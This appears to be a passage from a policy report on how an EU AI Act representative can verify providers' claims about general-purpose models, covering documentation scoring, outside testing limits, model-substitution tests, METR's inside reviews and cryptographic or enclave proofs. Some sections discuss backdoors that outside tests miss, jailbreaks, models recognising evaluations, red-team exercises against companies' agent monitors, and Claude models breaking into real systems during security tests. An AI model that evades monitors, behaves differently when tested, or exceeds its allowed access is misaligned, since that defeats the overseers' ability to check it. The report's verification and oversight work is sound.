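The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the duties for general-purpose models more broadly, and most of them are easier to check. The representative needs little technical skill to read the copyright policy, find the training-data summary and confirm that companies building on the model have received the information they need. The training figures in the technical documentation are harder to check, including the count of operations that usually triggers the safety duties.

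A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (mainly the model's weights) for each token of text. Suppose a file lists 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying these by six gives 1.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold of 10^25. If the same file put the total at 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold, the representative should ask why. There might be a good reason. For example, many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule should then count only those.

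The file must also include the training time and energy use. The energy figure may not be an independent check on the computing total, because a provider that does not know its energy use may estimate it from the computing resources. The Commission can adopt rules on how to measure both figures, with the aim of "comparable and verifiable documentation", but a provider that invented a consistent set of numbers would still pass. To rule this out, the representative would need training logs, computing bills or some kind of signed record from the hardware.

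### How published documents have scored

Several groups have graded AI companies' documents, mostly the published versions. A representative may be able to see more, since the Code lets companies publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports that leave out sensitive details.

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Some of the criteria resemble provisions of the Code. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, so low scores were to be expected. But a company with the median score could have tripled it, to 54%, by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion.

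These scores measure written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they write down. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues point out that without an independent audit, outsiders cannot tell a careful company with thin documents from a careless one with detailed documents. They also did not score the quality of the promised processes, so a company could earn marks for setting a threshold that was far too high.

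Other studies have looked at whether the documentation is complete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored 50 models on a framework with 23 subsections, giving 45% of the weight to safety evaluation and critical risks. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. The whole evaluation cost less than $3, so cost is no reason for a representative to skip this kind of check. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, assessed 39 models from 13 providers using 21 questions based on the AI Act's documentation criteria. The average score was 64%. The Swiss model Apertus 70B, which its developers designed with the AI Act in mind, scored highest at 90%. Developers who set out to produce good documentation seem able to do so.

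xAI did about as well as Anthropic in the *Atlas*, but Stelling and colleagues gave it 16%, less than half of Anthropic's score, and the Future of Life Institute gave it an F. For the institute's index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The experts found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. The three studies used different material at different times, so their results can all be right, but a representative who saw only the 80% from the *Atlas* would be badly misled about the company.

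The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) compared companies' safety practices with the Code more directly, and judged that they fell short of it and other emerging standards. Its reviewers stressed a persistent gap between published frameworks and what companies do. A company can sign the Code and still be graded poorly. Mistral had signed the full Code by the time of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which ranked it lowest among the full signatories, and Mistral came last in the institute's 2026 index.

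None of these studies establishes that a company has broken the law. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* is closest to a representative's work, because it matches public documents from more than a dozen companies to individual measures in a draft of the Code. It expressly does not assess whether any company complies.

### What a pass is worth

An example with assumed numbers shows how much a representative can learn when a provider's documents pass. The numbers are not estimates for real companies.

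Suppose 20 of 100 providers are in breach. Suppose also that compliant providers pass the document check only 95% of the time, because even honest companies sometimes have muddled paperwork, and that providers in breach pass 80% of the time. Then 76 of the 80 compliant providers pass, and so do 16 of the 20 in breach. Of the 92 that pass, 16 are in breach, so a pass lowers the representative's estimate of the chance of breach only slightly, from 20% to about 17%.

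If a stricter check passed only 30% of providers in breach, the same 76 compliant providers would pass, but only 6 of those in breach would. The chance that a passing provider is in breach would then be 6 in 82, or about 7%.

The general formula is

P(breach after a pass) = (b × f) / (b × f + (1 − b) × c)

where b is the share of providers in breach, f is how often they pass, and c is how often compliant providers pass. What counts is the gap between f and c. If both were 95%, a pass would leave the chance of breach at exactly 20%. Raising c hardly helps: if every compliant provider passed the weaker check, the result would still be about 17%. The starting share matters much more. If half of all providers were in breach, a pass would leave a 46% chance of breach on the weaker check and 24% on the stricter one.

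Providers can also prepare for a document check, which raises f. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has released an example safety framework that anyone may copy, with sections on risk assessment, safeguards, security and responsibility (METR, 2025). The template helps honest companies, but a company could also use it to produce a well-organised framework without doing much of what the framework describes.

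Failing the check provides more information than passing it, which provides little. Four compliant providers and four in breach fail the weaker check, so a failure raises the chance of breach from 20% to 50%. A representative who finds a fault therefore has good reason to press the provider about it.

The 80% is also an average over very different breaches. The check will almost always find a missing training-data summary, but almost never a test result that the provider suppressed. Suppose the check catches every breach that shows in the documents, and that providers whose breaches are all hidden pass as often as compliant ones. For the overall figure to be 80%, about 84% of the providers in breach must then have only hidden breaches. They make up 16.8% of all providers before the check and 17.4% of those that pass. Reading the same documents again would not lower that share, because the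 first check already caught every visible breach, so the representative needs evidence that the provider did not write.

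## What testing from outside and access from inside can show

The model's behaviour is the easiest evidence for a representative to get without relying on what the provider has written. Like any customer, the representative can open an account, send questions to the released model and read its answers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on the access AI auditors need, treats this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. The representative tests the model that customers are using today, whereas a Model Report might describe an older version. The tests also don't depend on the model's internal design, so the representative can repeat them after every update.

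Outside testing is most useful when it finds a fault. If the provider writes that its model refuses to help with chemical weapons, and the model helps on the fourth attempt, the representative can disprove the statement without seeing internal records. The representative may need a chemist to confirm that the model's answer would actually help someone make a weapon.

### What a clean result is worth

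A test that finds no fault is harder to interpret. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer with probability p each time, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no dangerous answer in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

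The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly, and statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After 300 trials without a failure, the representative can put the failure rate below about 1%. If one of the 300 had failed, the limit would be about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on how much people use the model. If users sent 10 million requests of the tested kind each day, that rate would mean 100,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. At an assumed one cent per trial, that would cost $30,000, which a representative might just be able to afford, but somebody would also have to judge three million answers. If each trial were a long task for an AI agent and cost $20, the total would be $60 million.

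The rule also covers only the kind of trial the representative ran. If all 300 questions were in English, the result gives no upper limit on the failure rate in Hungarian. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter. They conclude that outside testing is unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (behaviour that appears only after a hidden trigger).

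Outside testing can miss a backdoor even though whoever planted it can set it off every time. If the trigger is a string of eight random letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, so even three million tests would almost certainly miss it.

Attackers can also keep trying. A jailbreak that fails in all 300 test trials could still have a success rate as high as about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

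The public interface combines the model with filters that screen its inputs and outputs, and Casper and colleagues note that an outside tester cannot study these parts separately. When the service refuses a question about pathogens, the representative cannot tell whether the model alone could have answered it. This matters if somebody steals the weights, because the thief would not have to run the filters.

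The provider can also watch the tests, because every request passes through its servers. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can change the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying flaw. A representative would therefore do better to test from accounts that the provider does not know about, even though it acts as the provider's agent. The provider may soon suspend such an account, because several hundred questions about pathogens look like an attack. The mandate could authorise the tests, but then the provider would know who was running them.

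Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which weakens the evidence from any test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may do this more often than the company believes.

METR regularly tests public models for abilities that could speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Since specialists have trouble measuring them, a representative with no technical staff should not expect to do better.

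### Which model is behind the interface

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also makes the stronger claim that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the interface gives the representative the same model as everyone else, and the provider's documents are relevant only if the provider evaluated that same model. The representative can't confirm either condition from the model's name, because a provider might serve a compressed copy to save money or update the model without renaming it.

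*Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) treats the question as a standard statistical problem. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a reference copy of the model and from the interface, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same source. A single pair of answers is not enough, because a model usually answers the same prompt differently each time.

One version of the test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It then computes

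difference = (average agreement within the reference answers) + (average agreement within the interface answers) − 2 × (average agreement between the two sets)

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two interface answers also agree at 12, and a reference answer and an interface answer agree at only 10. The difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. To see whether 4 is a lot, the tester splits all the answers at random into two groups, recomputes the figure, and repeats this many times. If only one split in a hundred gives 4 or more, chance is a poor explanation, and the interface is probably serving something other than the reference model.

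Gao and colleagues tried their test on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. Some of the differences may have had innocent causes, but a customer who relied on the model's name alone would have missed them.

Later work has been less encouraging. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a service tries to avoid detection, for example by sending only a random share of requests to a cheaper model. When they also tested smaller models against compressed copies of themselves, the test's power, meaning its chance of noticing a real substitution, stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would catch about as many substitutions by raising alarms at random.

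Honest services can also fail the test. Cai and colleagues found large differences between copies of the same model at a reputable service, because different software for running a model can change its answers. A failed test would give a representative good reason to question the provider, but it would not prove wrongdoing.

For a closed model, the larger obstacle is that only the provider has a reference copy. The representative can detect that the model has changed by comparing answers saved in March with answers from June, but this comparison would not show that the March model was the one in the provider's evaluation report. The provider could supply reference answers, but it would then be choosing the standard for its own test. It would be better for an independent evaluator to save answers during pre-release testing and give them to the representative afterwards. Cryptographic methods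 could in principle replace these statistical comparisons with something closer to proof.

### When anyone can download the weights

Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, so the representative can run its own copy. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes. To run it, the representative would have to rent a server with several graphics processors, which a firm that takes the job seriously can afford.

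A representative that has the model's weights avoids many of the problems with a public interface, because it can run the model without the provider's filters and without the provider seeing the questions. It can check that it has the right file by computing a short digital fingerprint of the weights and comparing it with one the provider has published. Even a tiny change to the file would produce a different fingerprint. If the provider also sells access through a hosted service, the representative can use its copy as the reference for the test that Gao and colleagues describe.

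The representative can also use the file to check part of the training figures in the technical documentation. It can count the parameters itself, which confirms one of the two numbers in the rule of thumb for training compute, but it has to rely on the provider for the other, the number of training tokens.

Most importantly, the representative can change the model. Casper and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a way to find harmful abilities that a model has but does not normally show. If a model that refuses every question about pathogens answers them well after a few days of extra training, its refusals were a weak safeguard, and anyone who downloads the model can remove them too. For an open model, this test is closer to real use than a test of the original version. The test requires skilled staff and might leave a dangerous model on the representative's own server.

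The weights contain no record of how the provider behaved, such as how it tested the model or whether it ignored a warning from its staff. They also contain little information about incidents, and even the provider may not know how people use copies on their own machines. While OpenAI was preparing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, METR reviewed the method of the company's safety experiments and made recommendations. Only OpenAI could provide the details of those experiments, even though anyone would soon be able to test the model.

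Testing can also come too late. A representative who finds a serious fault in an open model a week after its release can report it, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### What each kind of access adds

Casper and colleagues published their argument in January 2024, when, as far as the public knew, external audits of leading models were mostly outside testing. They distinguish five kinds of access. Outside testing is what they call black-box access, and the other four are forms of inside access.

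| Kind of access | What the examiner gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test questions, manual attacks, attacks developed on other models |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model, without copying the weights | Attacks computed from the model's internals, study of its mechanisms, fine-tuning |
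| White-box | The weights themselves | The same methods, and a copy to keep |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, internal test results | Checks of the provider's methods and data, and better-aimed tests |

The attacks in the middle rows are more efficient because they use the model's internals. Software can calculate which small change to a prompt would push the model furthest towards a forbidden answer, make that change and repeat. An examiner without this access has to guess which changes might work and test them by running the prompt.

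"De facto white-box" access lets an examiner run the same attacks it could run with its own copy of the weights, but through a controlled connection or in a supervised room, where nobody can copy them. This addresses the provider's most reasonable objection to giving a representative access, which is that it does not want its weights on a server in Tallinn.

In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google claimed that methods such as checking inputs and outputs will always be better than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, since the program that runs a model reveals little about what the model has learned. Its argument is weaker against access to weights or internal test results.

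The two papers on access agree more than their titles suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls black-box access necessary and leaves open when an audit needs more. Casper and colleagues do not call outside tests useless, and they ask auditors to state what access they had so that readers can judge the result. A representative should do the same, because "We tested the model and found no problems" could describe an afternoon with a chatbot or three months with the weights.

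In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose a scale of four *AI Assurance Levels*. The higher the level, the more confident the auditor can be. An audit at level 1, "limited assurance", typically takes a few weeks. The auditor gets an interface to several versions and settings of one system, and limited non-public information about the system and the company's decisions on it.

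Level 2, "moderate assurance", takes months at least. The auditor can remove the safeguards and examine each one, read samples of the training and testing logs, and see how the company allocates its computing power. The auditor also receives unredacted safety documents and records of past incidents and decisions, and can interview staff in several departments. Assurance at the highest level should hold up even if a company tries to deceive its auditors.

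A representative with only a public account does not reach level 1, because it sees one version of the model in its normal settings. It could reach level 1 with a well-written mandate. The provider would have to give it access to a few more versions and share some internal records, which is much less than handing over the weights. But level 1 offers only limited confidence and requires several weeks of skilled work on each model.

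### METR's work inside the companies

METR has had more inside access to frontier AI companies than most outsiders, and its 2026 reviews give some idea of what a local representative misses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk from AI agents the companies use internally, which customers cannot test.

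Attacks on safeguards produced some of the most practical findings. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found several new weaknesses. Neither exercise took many people, and a reader of a Model Report could not have found these faults, because the companies did not know about them.

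The October review of Anthropic's August Risk Report was more modest. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. They examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

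Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have revealed a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

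In this review, METR's experts were in effect checking a document, with access to the internal text. They learned more than they could have from the public version, including a reason to worry about the monitoring, but their conclusion was still a best guess. A representative who obtained the same document would probably learn less from it, since few representatives have METR's experience. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR reports that it did not change any of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

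### The assessment of research speed

METR went much further than this review in a longer project at Anthropic, which examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. That matters for safety because tests and safeguards that suit today's models may not suit much stronger ones a few months later. METR's staff worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and that METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models for the work.

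*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared with it: measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR also held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. It did not try the unreleased models itself and did not ask to, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

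The project therefore does not fit neatly into one level of the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. METR had the kind of interviews and computing records that the scale places at level 2, but less access to the models under study than an auditor would have at level 1. That was reasonable for studying the pace of research, but it would not be enough to determine whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

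METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index of many test scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The internal scores of unreleased models make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz writes that somebody who saw only the public models could argue this. Outside testers could not have produced the internal scores because they had no access to the unreleased models.

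Even with inside access, the estimate remained uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work could differ.

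### The August report and what stayed hidden

The same access let METR compare what Anthropic had published with what it had written privately. In the public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

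The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR found that the Risk Report had understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then.

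Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, judged from the public text that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

The public sentence matched the central estimate, so it was not clearly false, and a reader checking the public report for contradictions would probably have accepted it. The fault shows only when someone compares the two versions. A representative could do this without technical equipment if the provider gave it both. The duty to "enable" the representative probably covers a document like this.

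The public cannot make the same comparison for METR's own assessment. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even in the unredacted material, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

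On 15 October, three weeks before this assessment came out, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Six METR employees now have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can still require some redactions.

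### What outsiders find in the logs

Internal records can also contain events that nobody knew to look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, in a set of transcripts the search had missed, while assembling material to share with METR.

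Three cases in 141,000 is about one in 47,000. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 141,000 runs under the same conditions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. No customer could have reproduced those conditions, because the models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds before release.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed, and the company reports no further cases of similar severity. Only the provider could have run that search. But the fourth case was found because staff were preparing records for an outsider. A representative who regularly asked for such records might sometimes lead a provider to find cases it had missed, even if the representative understood only part of what it received.

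A representative would find it harder to match METR's analysis. METR had two and a half people work for eleven weeks, or about 27 weeks of full-time work, on one question at one company. It also raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, far more than most representatives could spend on technical staff. Providers also have a legitimate worry about security. Attackers stole one of METR's keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A small representative with the internal records of several AI developers would be an attractive target.

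A representative can instead rely on an evaluator's published conclusions, which are at least not the provider's own. It then has to trust the evaluator's judgement and trust that the provider gave the evaluator a fair selection of records. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important as well as access. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the analysis of Anthropic's research speed, because most of the key evidence is redacted.

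## Proofs that do not require handing over the model

A provider can use cryptography or special hardware to prove certain facts about its model's weights without sharing the weights. Article 54 does not mention such proofs, so a representative who wants them has to ask for them in the mandate.

### Committing to a model

The process starts with a *commitment*. The provider runs the model's weights file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and gives the string to its representative. Anyone can use the same kind of string to check a downloaded open model, but here the representative never sees the file.

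A good commitment is *binding*, because nobody knows a practical way to find different weights with the same fingerprint, so the provider cannot swap the model later and claim it is unchanged. It is also *hiding*, because nobody can work out the weights from it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers can make such a commitment in practice by publishing hashes of their weights and training data.

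Many systems use a tree of hashes. The provider cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. It can later reveal a single block and prove that the block belongs to the committed file by supplying a few of the other hashes, about twenty for a file of a million blocks.

A fingerprint alone proves very little, because a provider could submit the fingerprint of a harmless model and serve a dangerous one. The representative also needs evidence that the safety tests used the fingerprinted weights and that the same weights produce the answers European customers receive.

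### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such proofs to verify a model's test results.

Let c be the fingerprint, H the hash function and f the model's calculation. If the provider claims that the model answers question x with y, it has to prove that

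there are weights W such that H(W) = c and f(x, W) = y

The representative knows c, x and y, but not W. The proof works roughly like this:

1. The provider runs the model on x and records the intermediate results.
2. It commits to these results, just as it committed to the weights.
3. A hash of the commitments determines a set of random checks. The provider cannot pick results that suit the checks, because changing a result changes the checks.
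4. The provider answers the checks, mixing in random numbers so that the answers do not give away the weights.
5. The representative's software confirms that the answers agree with one another and with c.

Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and mathematicians have long known how to check the results with a few random tests instead of repeating billions of calculations. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Recomputing the product in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes only three million.

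If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost always differ. When all the arithmetic is modulo a prime near two billion, the chance that they match anyway for a random r is at most about one in two billion. Modern proof systems rely on more elaborate checks of this kind, which also work when the checker cannot see the tables.

For a whole test, the provider proves each answer and bundles the proofs. South and colleagues also describe a version in which the provider proves only the final score and keeps the individual answers private. This would suit tests about weapons, where a correct answer may be dangerous. Somebody then has to check the scoring program, because the representative cannot see the answers and rescore them.

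The representative has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but does not have to trust the provider or a chip maker.

### What these proofs cost

The technology has improved quickly. In 2024, South and colleagues demonstrated their system on small image models and on nanoGPT, a small language model patterned on OpenAI's GPT-2. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that zkLLM, another system from 2024, needed 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters.

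In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a much faster prototype. The company's researchers built it with colleagues at universities and cryptography firms, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. The model uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the program that makes the proofs needs one 80 GB data-centre GPU and about 290 GB of ordinary memory. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads.

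Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that proving a batch of 24 requests takes about 224 seconds. At that speed, a provider could prove the results of a test with 1,000 short questions in about 2.6 hours. Even a small firm acting as the representative could download the 19 GB of proofs and check them in under five hours, without a GPU.

Proving every answer would take far too much GPU time. Pogorelec puts the GPU time for a proof at 72 to 94 times that of an ordinary answer, so proving one answer in a hundred would add 72% to 94% to the provider's GPU time.

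FlashProve can also handle only 1,024 tokens at a time, or very roughly 750 words. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that, by default, it checks only the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token in a reply against a looser standard. One token is enough for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a letter. But to find out whether an AI agent can break into a computer network, testers may have to let it work for hours and produce hundreds of thousands of tokens.

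Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies and can handle 16,384 tokens. On one GPU, it took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model, and Solberg estimates the cost at 6.4 cents. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. It is better suited to open models, where a representative could use it to confirm that a hosted service runs the published weights.

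### The model in the proof and the model customers use

Companies run their models with floating-point numbers, which computers round slightly differently depending on the hardware and how they group requests. A proof needs exact results, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

This version does not always behave like the original. Solberg reports that the most likely next token in FlashProve's version differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model, the figure is 13.7%. Test scores may differ less. Sable's versions of two newer models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A gap that small hardly matters unless the score is close to a threshold.

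Song's FlashProve-Next avoids the substitute and checks the floating-point calculation itself, allowing for normal rounding. To save time, it checks only random parts. At the default setting, a provider could skip almost half the work on every reply and still pass. Reducing that share to 10% takes 6.6 times as many samples. Song has run the full set of checks for a reply only on models with up to 0.6 billion parameters, so FlashProve-Next is far behind FlashProve in scale.

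Other shortcuts give up some secrecy or certainty. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a few sampled parts of the calculation for a model with 70 billion parameters, but it does not claim to hide the weights or to authenticate the whole answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes proofs that take 12 milliseconds to check, but each one includes some of the model's weights.

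### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a part of a processor that runs a program without letting the computer's owner read or change it. When the program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so someone far away can check which program is running before sending it data.

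*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks this way. The provider would send its encrypted weights into the enclave, and the representative would send the test questions. A program agreed on by both sides would fingerprint the weights, run the test and produce a signed statement with the fingerprint and the score. The representative would then check the signature and confirm that the agreed program had run.

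With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider does the calculation itself, so it has to see the test questions and could train its next model on them. An enclave can keep the questions secret from the provider and the model secret from the representative, so the representative can use the same test again.

Enclaves also add far less than FlashProve's 72-fold overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts their overhead at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Song cites a performance loss of 15.4% on NVIDIA's H100 chip when it handles one request at a time, but only 2.9% when it handles 64. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) lists several earlier projects that chose enclaves for their lower overhead when certifying a model's performance, fairness or safety scores.

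The largest models need several GPUs working together, which used to be a serious obstacle to testing them inside an enclave. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described GPU enclaves as limited to one chip. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described a newer generation that encrypts the links between GPUs, so one protected system can include several. That probably makes it possible to test very large models inside an enclave. Covering a whole frontier training run is harder because it can involve thousands of chips.

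With an enclave, the representative has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A design flaw or a stolen signing key could let someone sign a false result. Researchers have also found practical attacks. *Attestable Audits* cites one called BadRAM, which makes two memory addresses point to the same location. A provider that keeps the machine in its own building has more opportunity to tamper with it than most attackers do. Running the test on a rented server in another company's data centre would reduce that risk.

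Somebody also has to read the test program, because the signature only shows which program ran. If the program counts refusals as wrong answers, the enclave will still sign the misleading score.

### Evidence about training

A representative may also want to check how the provider trained the model, for instance to confirm the number of operations or the training-data summary.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) look for ways a developer can convince a verifier that certain data produced a given set of weights. During training, the developer logs the data and saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. The verifier can then repeat a stretch of training from one checkpoint and see whether it leads to the next.

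Two techniques make it harder to fake the log. In the first, the developer commits in advance to a random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so it cannot search afterwards for a seed that makes a false log fit. The second relies on the tendency of a model to do briefly better on examples it has just seen. If the log lists certain documents as the most recent training data, the checkpoint should predict them a little better than similar documents. In experiments, these methods detected a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack from earlier research on the problem.

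This check is a form of inside access because the verifier needs the checkpoints and the data. A representative could avoid handling them by having the check run in an enclave.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZKAudit, a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs. The developer commits to its data and takes the order of the training examples from a public source of random numbers. It then proves each step of the training and commits to the final weights. A user can ask about the data or the weights, such as whether the training set contained a copyrighted work, and the developer answers with a proof. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues report that an audit can cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

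Proofs are much harder to produce for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the largest model takes about half an hour, and the longest proving time for a sample of 512 tokens is 130.6 seconds. If a frontier training run used 15 trillion tokens, proving all of them one sample after another at that speed would take about 120,000 years. A verifier could therefore check only a tiny random selection of the samples.

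Even a complete proof of training would start from whatever data the developer committed to. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not protect against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the data before training.

### Chips and data centres

A provider could produce all of these proofs for its public model and never mention a more dangerous model that it uses internally. Finding that second model would require evidence about the provider's computers.

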